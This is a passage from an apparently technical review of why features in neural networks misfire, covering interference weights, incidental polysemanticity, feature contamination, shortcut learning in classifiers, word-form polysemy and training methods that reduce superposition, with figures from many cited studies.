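Biologists use the same reasoning to explain false alarms in the body's defences. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers an animal that hears a noise that might come from a lion. If running away uses 100 calories and staying when there is a lion would lose the animal 10,000, it should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. When the chance is right at that threshold, 99% of flights will be false alarms. Nesse applies this figure to all such flights, but the overall share is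 lower because the animal also runs from noises that very likely come from lions.

The best threshold depends on the stakes. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains 2% of the value of a legitimate card payment but loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because the refusal annoys the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above 3.8%, and a $100 payment if it is above 15.5%. A neuron's bias is the same whatever the network's input, so its threshold can vary with the stakes only if other signals into the neuron shift it.

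A language model's prediction loss penalises confident misses heavily. Suppose a feature raises the probability of some token from 0.1% to 20% when it fires. If that token comes next, the firing reduces the loss by $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats. If another token comes next, the firing has cut that token's probability by about a fifth, which raises the loss by 0.22 nats. The firing therefore lowers the average loss whenever the token it promotes has more than a 4% chance of coming next. For a weaker firing, which raises the probability only to 2%, the threshold is 0.6%.

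This could partly explain why the Arabic-script feature is so much less precise when it fires weakly. A small push towards Arabic characters raises the loss only slightly when it is wrong, so it can reduce the average loss even when the evidence for Arabic is weak. But a slight error in the direction that the SAE learned would produce the same pattern.

The threshold formula simplifies by treating firing as a yes-or-no choice with known penalties. Most features vary in strength, and a later layer can discount a weak firing. The training loss is also calculated only from the final prediction, so training does not minimise a separate loss for each feature. The ratio of 50 to 1 is an illustration, and the real ratio will differ between features.

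### A toy model of interference weights

A misfire affects the output through the weights that lead from the feature to other parts of the model. When features share dimensions, these weights interfere too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this with the network that Elhage and colleagues had used to compress and restore a list of features. The network multiplies its input by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, so the matrix $U = W^\top W$ contains the direct effect of every input feature on every output feature. These effects are called virtual weights, and they follow from $W$, the only matrix the network stores.

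Since the task is to copy each feature, the ideal $U$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Olah and colleagues used 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature present 2% of the time. Of the 10,000 virtual weights, 100 connect a feature to itself and do the copying. The other 9,900 should be zero, but they can't all be zero with only 20 dimensions, so some become interference weights.

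Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of an interference weight:

- **Difference from an ideal network:** the interference is whatever remains after subtracting the weights that a network would have if it did not need to compress its features.
- **Effect on the loss:** a virtual weight is interference if setting it to zero leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it.

The two definitions can classify the same weight differently. Suppose a feature's connection to itself is 0.7 when the ideal value is 1. Under the definition that compares the network with an ideal one, the connection consists of a real weight of 1 and an interference of −0.3. Under the definition based on the loss, the whole 0.7 is real, because removing it would make the output worse. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply. A dictionary of ten million features has $10^{14}$ pairs, and the first definition requires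 computing an ideal weight for each pair, while the second requires removing each virtual weight in turn.

Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random start and plotted each virtual weight against its counterpart in the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The task requires the real weights, so training produces them from any start. Interference weights depend on how the features are arranged, which differs between runs. After longer training, the real weights matched perfectly across the two networks. The interference weights became more orderly but still did not match.

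In this simple network, the real weights are mostly larger than the interference, so a researcher could ignore the small ones. This may not work in a trained language model. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the base64 feature's weights to sensible outputs overlap in size with its weights to senseless ones. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap with a network that had to imitate a more complex set of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. But they could not find a version that kept both the overlap and the other properties they wanted once training had converged. They describe the work as informal and ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

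*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) rebuilt the version with 128 features and directly tested whether interference weights do harm. It ranked the virtual weights by importance and set all but the top ones to zero. With the best ranking method, the reduced network had a lower test loss than the intact one, so training had left in place some weights that made the network worse.

### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

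In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has a residual stream of 256 numbers, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. Its layer contains an MLP and four attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model has no biases or normalisation steps, so multiplying its matrices gives the exact virtual weights.

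The MLP's neurons are polysemantic, so the researchers replaced them with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They added the transcoder's errors back separately to keep the model's output the same. Each input is a token at a position, and a connection can start from any of the 4,096 tokens or 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible starting points.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to output logits | 21.0 million |
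| Tokens and positions to output logits, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions to features | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Features to output logits | 16.8 million |
| Pairs of tokens and positions, setting how much attention one pays to the other | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters. Turner and colleagues measured two properties of these weights. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the logit of token $j$, it is

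$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\,\big].$$

A large weight can have almost no effectiveness if token $j$ is very improbable whenever the weight's source is active. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when the weight is removed, so it is positive for a weight that improves the predictions and negative for one that harms them.

#### Outvoting in the word ACETYLCHOLINE

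The training text includes some scientific titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output goes to the ending "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

The model still predicts "E", because a token's logit is the sum of contributions from several paths. Considered alone, attention gives its highest score to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". The direct path, which combines the current token with its position, gives its highest score to "Mrs". All three paths also give "E" a fairly high score, and in the sum it comes out on top. The following invented scores, which leave out the position, show how this works:

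| Candidate | Directly from "IN" | Through attention | Through the MLP | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 97.5% |
| ATION | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 1.8% |
| ely | 0 | 5 | −1 | 4 | 0.7% |
| utions | 5 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0.03% |

In this example, the direct contribution to "utions" is the largest number in its column, but removing it would lower the loss by only 0.0003 nats. Removing the smaller contribution to "E" would raise the loss by 0.39 nats. The gradient is also much smaller for the "utions" weight. It is proportional to the token's final probability, so once other paths have made "utions" unlikely, training has almost no error left to correct.

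In the real model, the "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and all the top endings were in capitals. The "utions" weight connects an input token directly to an output token, bypassing the transcoder, so it can't be an artefact of an imperfect dictionary.

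#### Where the harmful weights are

Harmful weights of every size occur elsewhere in the model. One feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet many of its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. By contrast, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on the Chinese full stop and on the opening bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights help a great deal.

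The researchers sampled 1,111 weights across the full range of effectiveness and estimated how helpful each was over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together. The most effective weights in the sample were all helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. We would expect this from the gradient, since a weight that often changes the output in the wrong direction produces a large and persistent error signal.

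Training can suppress a misfire that would matter. For example, one feature fires on line breaks in blocks of program code. Spaces and tabs in the same code receive a similar signal through attention, which would be enough to activate the feature. But strong negative weights from these tokens to the feature counteract that signal, so the feature fires on them only weakly. These negative weights are among the most effective and helpful ones leading to the feature.

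Turner and colleagues also removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text held out from training:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The intact model has a loss of 3.38, and a model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 8.32. Removing 70% of the virtual weights therefore lost about 0.2% of what the model gained from training. Removing weights in order of size was far more damaging. With only 1% of the virtual weights left, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

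Individual weights do little harm, but there are many of them. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and about 13% had no effect. The remaining 40% or so were harmful on average, though many were too close to zero to be sure. The helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones. Scaled up to all 331 million weights, the harmful effects would total roughly half a nat per token. This estimate is crude, because a few large values can dominate such a sample and the effects of separate removals don't simply add up. But it suggests that interference may do noticeable harm in total even when no single weight is worth correcting.

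### Why a harmful weight can't be deleted alone

The virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" is the dot product of two lists of 256 numbers, the encoding $e$ of "IN" and the output direction $u$ of "utions". The model does not store the weight itself. It has about 16.8 million direct connections from tokens to tokens, but they all come from two matrices with a total of 2.1 million parameters, so they cannot all be set independently.

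To reduce this one weight to zero by changing the encoding of "IN", the smallest possible adjustment subtracts the part of $e$ that lies along $u$:

$$e' = e - \frac{e \cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\, u.$$

The weight from "IN" to any other token with output direction $u_k$ then changes by

$$-(e \cdot u)\,\frac{u \cdot u_k}{\|u\|^2}.$$

Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/16. If the output directions are random and equally long, removing a weight of 5 raises or lowers the scores of the 4,095 other tokens, typically by about 0.3 each. Removing the weight also changes what the attention heads and the MLP receive from "IN". Adjusting the output direction of "utions" instead would change its score after every other token, including those it should follow, as in "solutions".

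Gradient descent acts on the same shared parameters, so it can remove the harmful weight only if the benefit outweighs all these side effects. The benefit is close to zero for a pair whose effect other paths already override. Turner and colleagues set virtual weights to zero in the expanded version of the model, where every connection has its own parameter, and they note that the original parameters allow no equivalent edit. The pruning results therefore show that the model's predictions hardly depend on most virtual weights, but not that a model of the same size could have been trained without them.

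Olah and colleagues argue that training the expanded version directly should make the interference weights disappear, although they list several complications. For example, the larger network might also learn things that the small one could not represent. Turner and colleagues argue that nothing would make the "utions" weight large if training could set it independently. Both arguments are plausible, but training a wider model on the same text would provide stronger evidence. If shared dimensions are the cause, the weight from "IN" to "utions" should shrink in the wider model.

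### Whether the result holds for larger models

The model in this experiment differs from a commercial language model in ways that could increase or reduce interference. It was trained on only 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of its harmful weights. But in the toy networks, longer training made interference weights more orderly without eliminating them, so we shouldn't expect it to remove them all from this model.

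Turner and colleagues also trained the model without weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss. Such weights may therefore be larger and more common in this model than in models trained with weight decay. Depth could also matter, because a model with many layers has more opportunities to cancel an interfering signal, but the signal also has more layers in which to activate other features.

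Some evidence of unused connections comes from a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In earlier work, researchers found many virtual weights in it whose source and target features were never active together across millions of tokens. They suggested these were interference weights but did not test whether removing them would change the loss.

Researchers don't yet know whether they need to examine such weights for safety. If they can ignore them, they might be able to understand a model by reading only its helpful connections. Even that would be a large task, because in the tiny model about 8 million virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and that is more than twice the number of parameters. Olah and colleagues think that interference weights can probably be ignored for alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), or at least that they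 matter much less than real weights. But they are not fully convinced, and they say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They also mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

The way outvoting works supports their caution, because effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over text like the training data, where other paths reliably suppress the wrong answer. In the invented example, if attention and the MLP contributed nothing, "utions" would have a probability of 86%. An unusual input could weaken the competing paths, or activate a source and target that never occur together in ordinary text. Turner and colleagues tested their pruned model on held-out text from the same collection, so the small rise in loss is good evidence about ordinary inputs but not about unusual ones.

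## Features kept from initialisation, shortcuts and side effects of learning

Features can misfire even when a network has plenty of dimensions to keep them separate. Training starts with random weights, changes them in small steps, and evaluates only the network's outputs on the training data, so it can leave features badly separated.

### Two features that start on the same neuron

Because a network's starting weights are random, every neuron initially responds slightly more to some features than to others. Training strengthens the responses that help. If one neuron happens to start with the strongest response to both dogs and aeroplanes, training may strengthen both responses while another neuron stays unused. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024).

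A preliminary report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the process in a small network. Like the network of Elhage and colleagues, it encodes a list of $n$ features and restores it, but it has at least as many neurons $m$ as features. Each training input contains a single feature at strength 1. If $W_i$ is the list of weights from feature $i$ to the neurons, the loss is

$$\sum_i \Big[\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |W_{ik}|\Big].$$

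The squared bracket is smallest when the network restores the feature at full strength. The sum over $j$ penalises interference. The sum over $k$ penalises the neurons' total activation, which favours using few neurons for each feature.

Leaving interference aside, gradient descent changes the size of each weight at a rate proportional to

$$\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda,$$

if we ignore constant factors. The growth is proportional to the weight's current size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights larger than $\lambda/(1-\|W_i\|^2)$ therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the squared length of $W_i$ is 0.9, the cutoff is 0.1, so a weight of 0.12 grows and a weight of 0.08 shrinks. The cutoff rises as the length approaches 1, until only one neuron carries the feature. This is usually the neuron that had the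 largest weight at the start.

Interference has little effect on which neuron comes to represent a feature, because at first each feature is spread thinly over all the neurons. It matters only once two features have become concentrated on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each feature activates the other's readout, and training quickly removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, each feature makes the other's readout negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Sharing the neuron then adds nothing to the loss, so both features stay.

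The idle neurons can't learn either feature later. Once the surviving weight stops changing, the cutoff equals that weight, so any smaller weight on another neuron shrinks back to zero.

In a network with $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about $n^2/4m$. For 256 features, this is 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons and 4 in a network of 4,096. It falls below one only at about 16,000 neurons. Experiments with 256 to 4,096 neurons agreed fairly well with the formula. Lecomte added in a comment that every weight in these experiments ended at zero or close to 1 or −1, so each feature had settled on single neurons.

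These shared neurons are less troublesome than the neuron for cats and cars. Each takes a positive value for one feature and a negative value for the other, and the network's output is correct for both. A neuron that ends in a ReLU can't do this because its output is never negative. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that such a neuron could still serve two features harmlessly if they never occurred in the same context and the context showed which one was present.

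A reader of the post objected that the result probably depends on never showing the network two features at once. If two features that share a neuron are both present, their signals cancel and the network detects neither. The reader expected sharing to become much rarer, or perhaps disappear, if features often occurred together. A co-author agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely coincide. The experiments did not vary how often features occurred together.

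Language models are also rarely trained with a penalty on total activation, but Shi and colleagues note that noise during training can preserve shared neurons too, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the penalty alone. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides separate evidence that initialisation matters. Toy networks whose biases started out negative on average had lower loss than the best network trained with the penalty, and their neurons were about as likely to respond to a single feature.

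### Tracing a shared neuron to its starting weights

Widening a network should affect incidental sharing and interference differently. A shortage of neurons ends when there are as many neurons as features, while incidental sharing only declines in proportion to $1/m$. This is hard to test in a language model because nobody knows how many features it has. Shi and colleagues stress that a list of a neuron's labels can't show why it responds to several things. Recovering more features than the layer has dimensions would be stronger evidence of superposition.

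Retraining from a different random start doesn't settle the cause either, since Olah and colleagues found that interference weights also change between runs. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a shared neuron, adding a little noise to the copies and training further, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature. Even if this separated the features, we wouldn't know why they had shared a neuron, because the extra neuron would also relieve a shortage of neurons.

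A better test would use the untrained model's starting weights to predict which features will share a neuron. Researchers could then change only those weights and see whether the pairs change after training. This would connect a particular shared neuron to particular chance values in the starting weights.

Existing studies of language models test only parts of this chain:

- *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compared five GPT-2 models trained from scratch and found neurons with highly correlated activations across them. Over 80% of these neurons remained universal at the next stages of training, and ablating them significantly increased the loss. Such neurons can't be accidents of one starting point, but the others might have many causes.
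- *Signal in the Noise* found pairs of unrelated SAE features that interfere in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. At least some unwanted overlaps therefore recur in models that were trained separately.
- Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the output probabilities of models trained from different seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. The models first became more alike and then diverged. Larger ones later converged again, but smaller ones never did.

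A random seed can affect the order of the training data as well as the starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work on fine-tuning the language model BERT in which both contributed to differences between seeds. Its own experiments vary the scale of the starting weights directly, but in image classifiers.

Comparing SAE features across models is also difficult because each SAE has its own random initialisation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that some features rarely reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different seed, although they lie in regions of activation space that do reappear. A feature may therefore be missing from a second model because of the SAE's seed rather than the model's. None of these studies tracks a shared neuron from its starting weights to the trained model, so it remains unknown how much of the polysemanticity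 in language models is incidental.

### Learning the background along with the object

Training can also attach an irrelevant property to a useful feature. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove that this happens in a simple task with two classes. Each input is

$$x = y\sum_{j \in \text{core}} z_j m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j m_j,$$

where the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The directions $m_j$ are all at right angles, and the strengths $z_j$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Core features change sign with the class, so they reveal the label. Background features have the same distribution in both classes, so they reveal nothing about it.

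The network has one layer of ReLU neurons, and each neuron pushes the output towards one class. The number of neurons is at least proportional to the number of features. Because the features don't overlap in the input and the background doesn't predict the label, neither entangled inputs nor a shortcut can explain the result.

Suppose a network classifies photographs of cats and dogs, and the brightness of the room is a background feature. When a cat photograph activates a cat neuron, the training step adds a little of the whole photograph, including its brightness, to the neuron's weights. A dog photograph that activated the same neuron would subtract a similar amount of brightness. But the neuron learns to stay off for dogs, and a ReLU passes back no gradient when it is off, so little cancels the brightness that cat photographs add.

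In the model, the push on a neuron's weight for background feature $j$ is proportional to

$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}[z_j\, a \mid \text{own class}] - \mathbb{E}[z_j\, a \mid \text{other class}]\Big),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose $z_j$ averages 0.5 and has little effect on whether the neuron is active. If the neuron is active on half of each class, the push is zero. If it is active on 95% of its own class and 5% of the other, the push is 0.225. Random starting weights give many neurons a slight lead towards one class, and learning the core features widens it until they are active on nearly all of their own class and almost none of the other.

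Zhang and colleagues prove that many neurons then learn a substantial amount of both kinds of feature, even with weight decay. In a network of linear neurons, no neuron is ever off, so the updates from the two classes cancel and the background weights stay close to zero. The ReLU causes the contamination here, although it can remove interference between features in other settings.

Contamination does little harm while the background stays within its usual range. The proof concerns test data whose background features become negative. This lowers the neurons' totals and can stop them from firing on their own class. The loss is close to zero on data like the training set but remains large on the shifted data.

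The proven failure is therefore a missed detection, but a shift in the other direction can cause misfires. Take one neuron for cats and one for dogs. In a cat photograph, the core features contribute 1 to the cat neuron and −1 to the dog neuron, and brightness adds the same amount to both:

| Brightness | Cat neuron | Dog neuron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in training | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
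| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Counting misfires alone could miss the more damaging effect of contamination. In this example, which uses invented values, the dog neuron misfires on the bright photograph but the classifier still outputs "cat", while on the dark photograph nothing misfires and the classifier gives no answer.

#### Evidence from image models

In simulations, contamination also appeared with other activation functions, with optimisers that adapt their step size, and when the label depended nonlinearly on the core features. Zhang and colleagues then looked for related effects in larger networks. Using CLIP, a family of models pretrained on a wide range of images, as teachers, they trained new networks of the same design to copy the teacher's internal representation of each image. The new networks did nearly as well as the teacher on images like those in training.

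The models that copied the teacher fell far behind on unfamiliar images. Across datasets based on ImageNet, a standard image collection, copying closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and the pretrained ones, and it did even worse on two other datasets. The results show that good targets don't guarantee robust features, but they don't establish that contamination is the cause.

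In a smaller experiment that is closer to the theory, Zhang and colleagues added red pixels around the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The red pixels were not correlated with the class. Visualisations of the trained network's features showed clear differences in colour. In the networks that copied CLIP, neurons became more selective between classes during training and less selective on unfamiliar images, as the theory predicts. But these results don't measure how much of the loss in accuracy comes from contamination.

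Contamination should leave a different pattern from interference. In the two-class model, neurons for both classes gain positive background weights. These should reappear after retraining from another seed, unlike interference weights. Contamination should also persist in a wider network, since the network in the proof already has enough neurons.

Zhang and colleagues tested image models, so their results don't show whether contamination is common in language models. Testing for it there would be harder, because almost any property of a text gives some information about the next word. A researcher would have to add a property and randomise it. Zhang and colleagues also conjecture, on preliminary evidence, that pretraining on varied data makes networks represent uncorrelated features linearly rather than remove them, which would make these features less harmful.

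### Why training prefers one cue to another

A shortcut, unlike brightness in the cat and dog example, predicts the label in the training data. If every dangerous request in a training set is in Spanish and every safe one is in English, a detector of danger and a detector of Spanish give the same answer on every example. They therefore have the same loss, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

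What the network learns then depends on which solution training reaches more easily. Simplicity bias is the tendency to settle on a simple feature when a more complex one predicts the answer equally well. "Simple" has no single definition here, but a linear classifier shows how a feature's small advantage can grow.

Suppose a cue changes the activations by 3 units along one direction, the real property changes them by 1 unit along another, and the two always occur together in the training data. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent keeps them in the ratio 3 to 1, because it adjusts each weight in proportion to its input. Each weight is then multiplied by its input, so the cue contributes 9 of a total score of 10 and the property contributes 1. When the cue and the property point to opposite classes, the score favours the cue's class by 8. Further training does little to increase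 the property's weight, because the score is already high on the training data and little error remains.

#### Contests between 37 features

In 2026, researchers measured such preferences in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They defined 37 either-or features, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and lying or accurate. For each usable pair of features, a language model wrote passages in all four combinations.

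The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish two opposite combinations, such as Spanish code and English prose, and tested them on Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that had learned language would put Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code, while one that had learned code would put English code there instead. The researchers trained on both possible pairings for each of the 663 usable pairs, which gave 1,326 contests. Some classifiers were made by fine-tuning the whole model, and others were linear probes on its activations, averaged over the passage.

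For each contest, they measured how strongly the classifier favoured feature $A$ over feature $B$ on the test passages, in log-odds. They found that one number per feature, its strength $s$, approximately predicted the result:

$$D(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B.$$

Chess ratings use the same idea, predicting a result from the difference between two players' ratings.

| Measurement | Fine-tuned model | Linear probe |
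|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly for a pair left out of the fit | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| $A$ beats $C$, when $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$ | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Average shift towards the losing feature when the text makes it more intense | 3.7 nats | 0.22 nats |

Language was among the strongest features, as was leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. When emotional tone was set against lying, the classifier followed tone. It put a truthful but emotional passage about the human skeleton in the class that had contained lies during training, and it put an unemotional, false description of tides driven by engines under the Atlantic in the truthful class. Used as a lie detector, this classifier would have misfired on the skeleton passage and failed to flag the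 one about tides.

For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how much it changed the average activations, as the linear calculation predicts. Fine-tuned models gave some inserted marks far more weight than expected from the activations. Instructions naming the intended feature usually moved the fine-tuned models towards it but barely moved the probes. With Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, fine-tuning was better at learning the safety-related features, especially harmfulness.

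Adding examples that separate the features helped, but not always. Classifiers trained on three of the four combinations handled the fourth correctly for 69% of the pairs. The method consistently failed when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, which happened mostly with safety behaviours such as lying. A few counterexamples may therefore not be enough to teach a model the property that matters most.

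These results are preliminary. An AI system did most of the work, and the researcher who wrote it up thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The experiments used classifiers trained on top of a language model, with perfectly matched features, so they don't show how often ordinary pretraining gives a model shortcut features of its own.

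The four combinations of cue and property provide a way to distinguish shortcuts from interference. A shortcut feature fires on the cue without the property and misses the property without the cue, whatever else the text contains, whereas interference depends on which other features are active. The distinction isn't always clear, because reversing the pairing sometimes changed which property the model learned. For example, the model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. These changes were more common between features whose activations were correlated, but the researchers could not find a rule that predicted them.

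### Word forms mistaken for shared concepts

In trained language models, the closest test of this kind uses words with several meanings. A neuron that fires on both "river bank" and "savings bank" may seem to store two concepts, but it may only detect the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated word from meaning with the same kind of four-way comparison, using 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

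In every model, the neurons' activations were more alike for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. If neurons had combined concepts regardless of their written form, activations would not have been more alike for the same word than for the same meaning.

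SAEs did not remove the effect. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on ambiguous words did not distinguish their meanings, and quadrupling the number of features in a GPT-2 SAE barely changed the share. A researcher who labelled such a feature "finance" would record a misfire whenever "bank" meant a river bank. Ait Hou and Hwa also give a less convincing example, a feature that fires for 232 ambiguous words, which they interpret as encoding word form. It fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly identify any particular word.

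The word's initial encoding may explain much of the result. Ait Hou and Hwa measure how much more overlap comes from word form than from meaning, relative to the full range of overlap. This measure is between 0.71 and 0.88 for the models' input token encodings, and in GPT-2's neurons it falls from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. They argue that the models do more than inherit the effect, but by their own criterion, that would require a higher value in the neurons than in the encodings. The figures fit a simpler account, in which the encoding carries the word's identity into the network and later layers gradually compute its meaning.

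Word form also explains only some polysemantic neurons. In Ait Hou and Hwa's data, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the same supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word, but they had chosen ambiguous words for the test. When they corrected the usual polysemanticity score for word form, only about 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one GPT-2 layer, and 10.4% on average across layers, were no longer classed as polysemantic. They call this a conservative lower bound, since the correction covers only the 50 clearest detectors for each word. The experiment doesn't test whether interference, incidental sharing or something else accounts for the neurons that stayed flagged.

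## Training changes that reduce overlap between features

If features misfire because they share dimensions and because rare errors barely affect the average loss, changing either condition should change how often they misfire. Researchers have tried training on adversarial examples, widening the network, setting most weights to zero, and shrinking the weights throughout training. Most of these experiments measure how much features overlap or how many features the network keeps. Hardly any count misfires, so the effect on misfires usually has to be calculated or assumed.

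### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alters each training input slightly, in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the network on the altered inputs as well as the originals. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer the intuition, without proof, that ordinary training minimises average interference between features, while adversarial training minimises worst-case interference.

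Gorton and Lewis tested adversarial training on the network that Elhage and colleagues had used to compress and restore features, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Half of the loss came from ordinary inputs and half from inputs altered by up to 10% of their length. At the same sparsity, adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair that they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features on average.

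In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) studied this question in the same kind of network. Elimadi counts any overlap between two directions as interference, but calls positive overlap harmful. A negative bias can still prevent positive overlap from causing misfires, as in the pentagon of five features.

Elimadi attributes the reduced overlap to the network dropping its weak features during adversarial training. An attack can easily change a weak feature, so outputting an estimate of it causes more error than the small amount from always outputting zero. The remaining features overlap less because there are fewer of them to fit into the same dimensions.

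To test this, Elimadi strengthened 30 features by multiplying their values by 6 and weakened 70 by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, which ranged from 78% to 90%. The ordinary network dropped none at 88% and 90%.

The design of the data makes this result likely. At 90% sparsity, an attack can change the input by a total of about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack could therefore create about 20 weak features at once in an input that has none. Dropping a weak feature also adds 900 times less squared error than dropping a strong one. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but real features may not divide so neatly into strong and weak. When all 100 features were equally strong, adversarial training still made the network drop more of them, but Elimadi chose the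 four sparsity levels because the difference appeared consistently there.

Elimadi did not count misfires, but dropping features makes it possible to avoid positive overlap. Twenty dimensions can hold at most 40 directions without positive overlap, so a network that stores 100 features must have some, while one that stores 30 can avoid it. Elimadi reports that the overlaps of the kept features added up to a negative number, often near −1, which is the total for a feature whose only overlap is with one pointing the opposite way. But the paper's formula for this total sums over the 20 dimensions instead of the 100 features, so the count of dropped features is stronger evidence. Any reduction in misfires also comes with a large loss of recall, since the network can no longer detect 70 of its 100 features.

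The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that the SAEs reconstructed the activations better when the classifier had been trained against stronger attacks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because overlapping features are harder for an SAE to separate. This evidence is indirect, since activations that vary along fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct.

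*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. It uses SAE activations to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference, and compares this with the number the layer has. Adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was demanding for the network's size, but networks with spare capacity could represent more features. Adversarial training also needs much more computation and usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered inputs.

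### Wider networks

Adding dimensions directly reduces the need for features to overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this is one reason larger language models have lower loss. They used almost the same toy network as Elhage and colleagues, but made some features much more common than others.

When a network has little superposition, it stores the most common features separately and drops the rest, so its loss comes from the features it lacks. If the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/m^{\alpha-1}$ as the width $m$ grows. For tokens in ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so widening the network would reduce the loss only very slowly.

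If the network instead stores nearly all its features, the loss comes mainly from their overlaps. The average squared overlap is about $1/m$, however evenly the network spreads its directions, so the loss should be proportional to $1/m$ unless a few features are far more common than the rest. Liu and colleagues trained toy networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. Under three patterns of feature frequency, the loss fell as $1/m^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.89 and 1.01.

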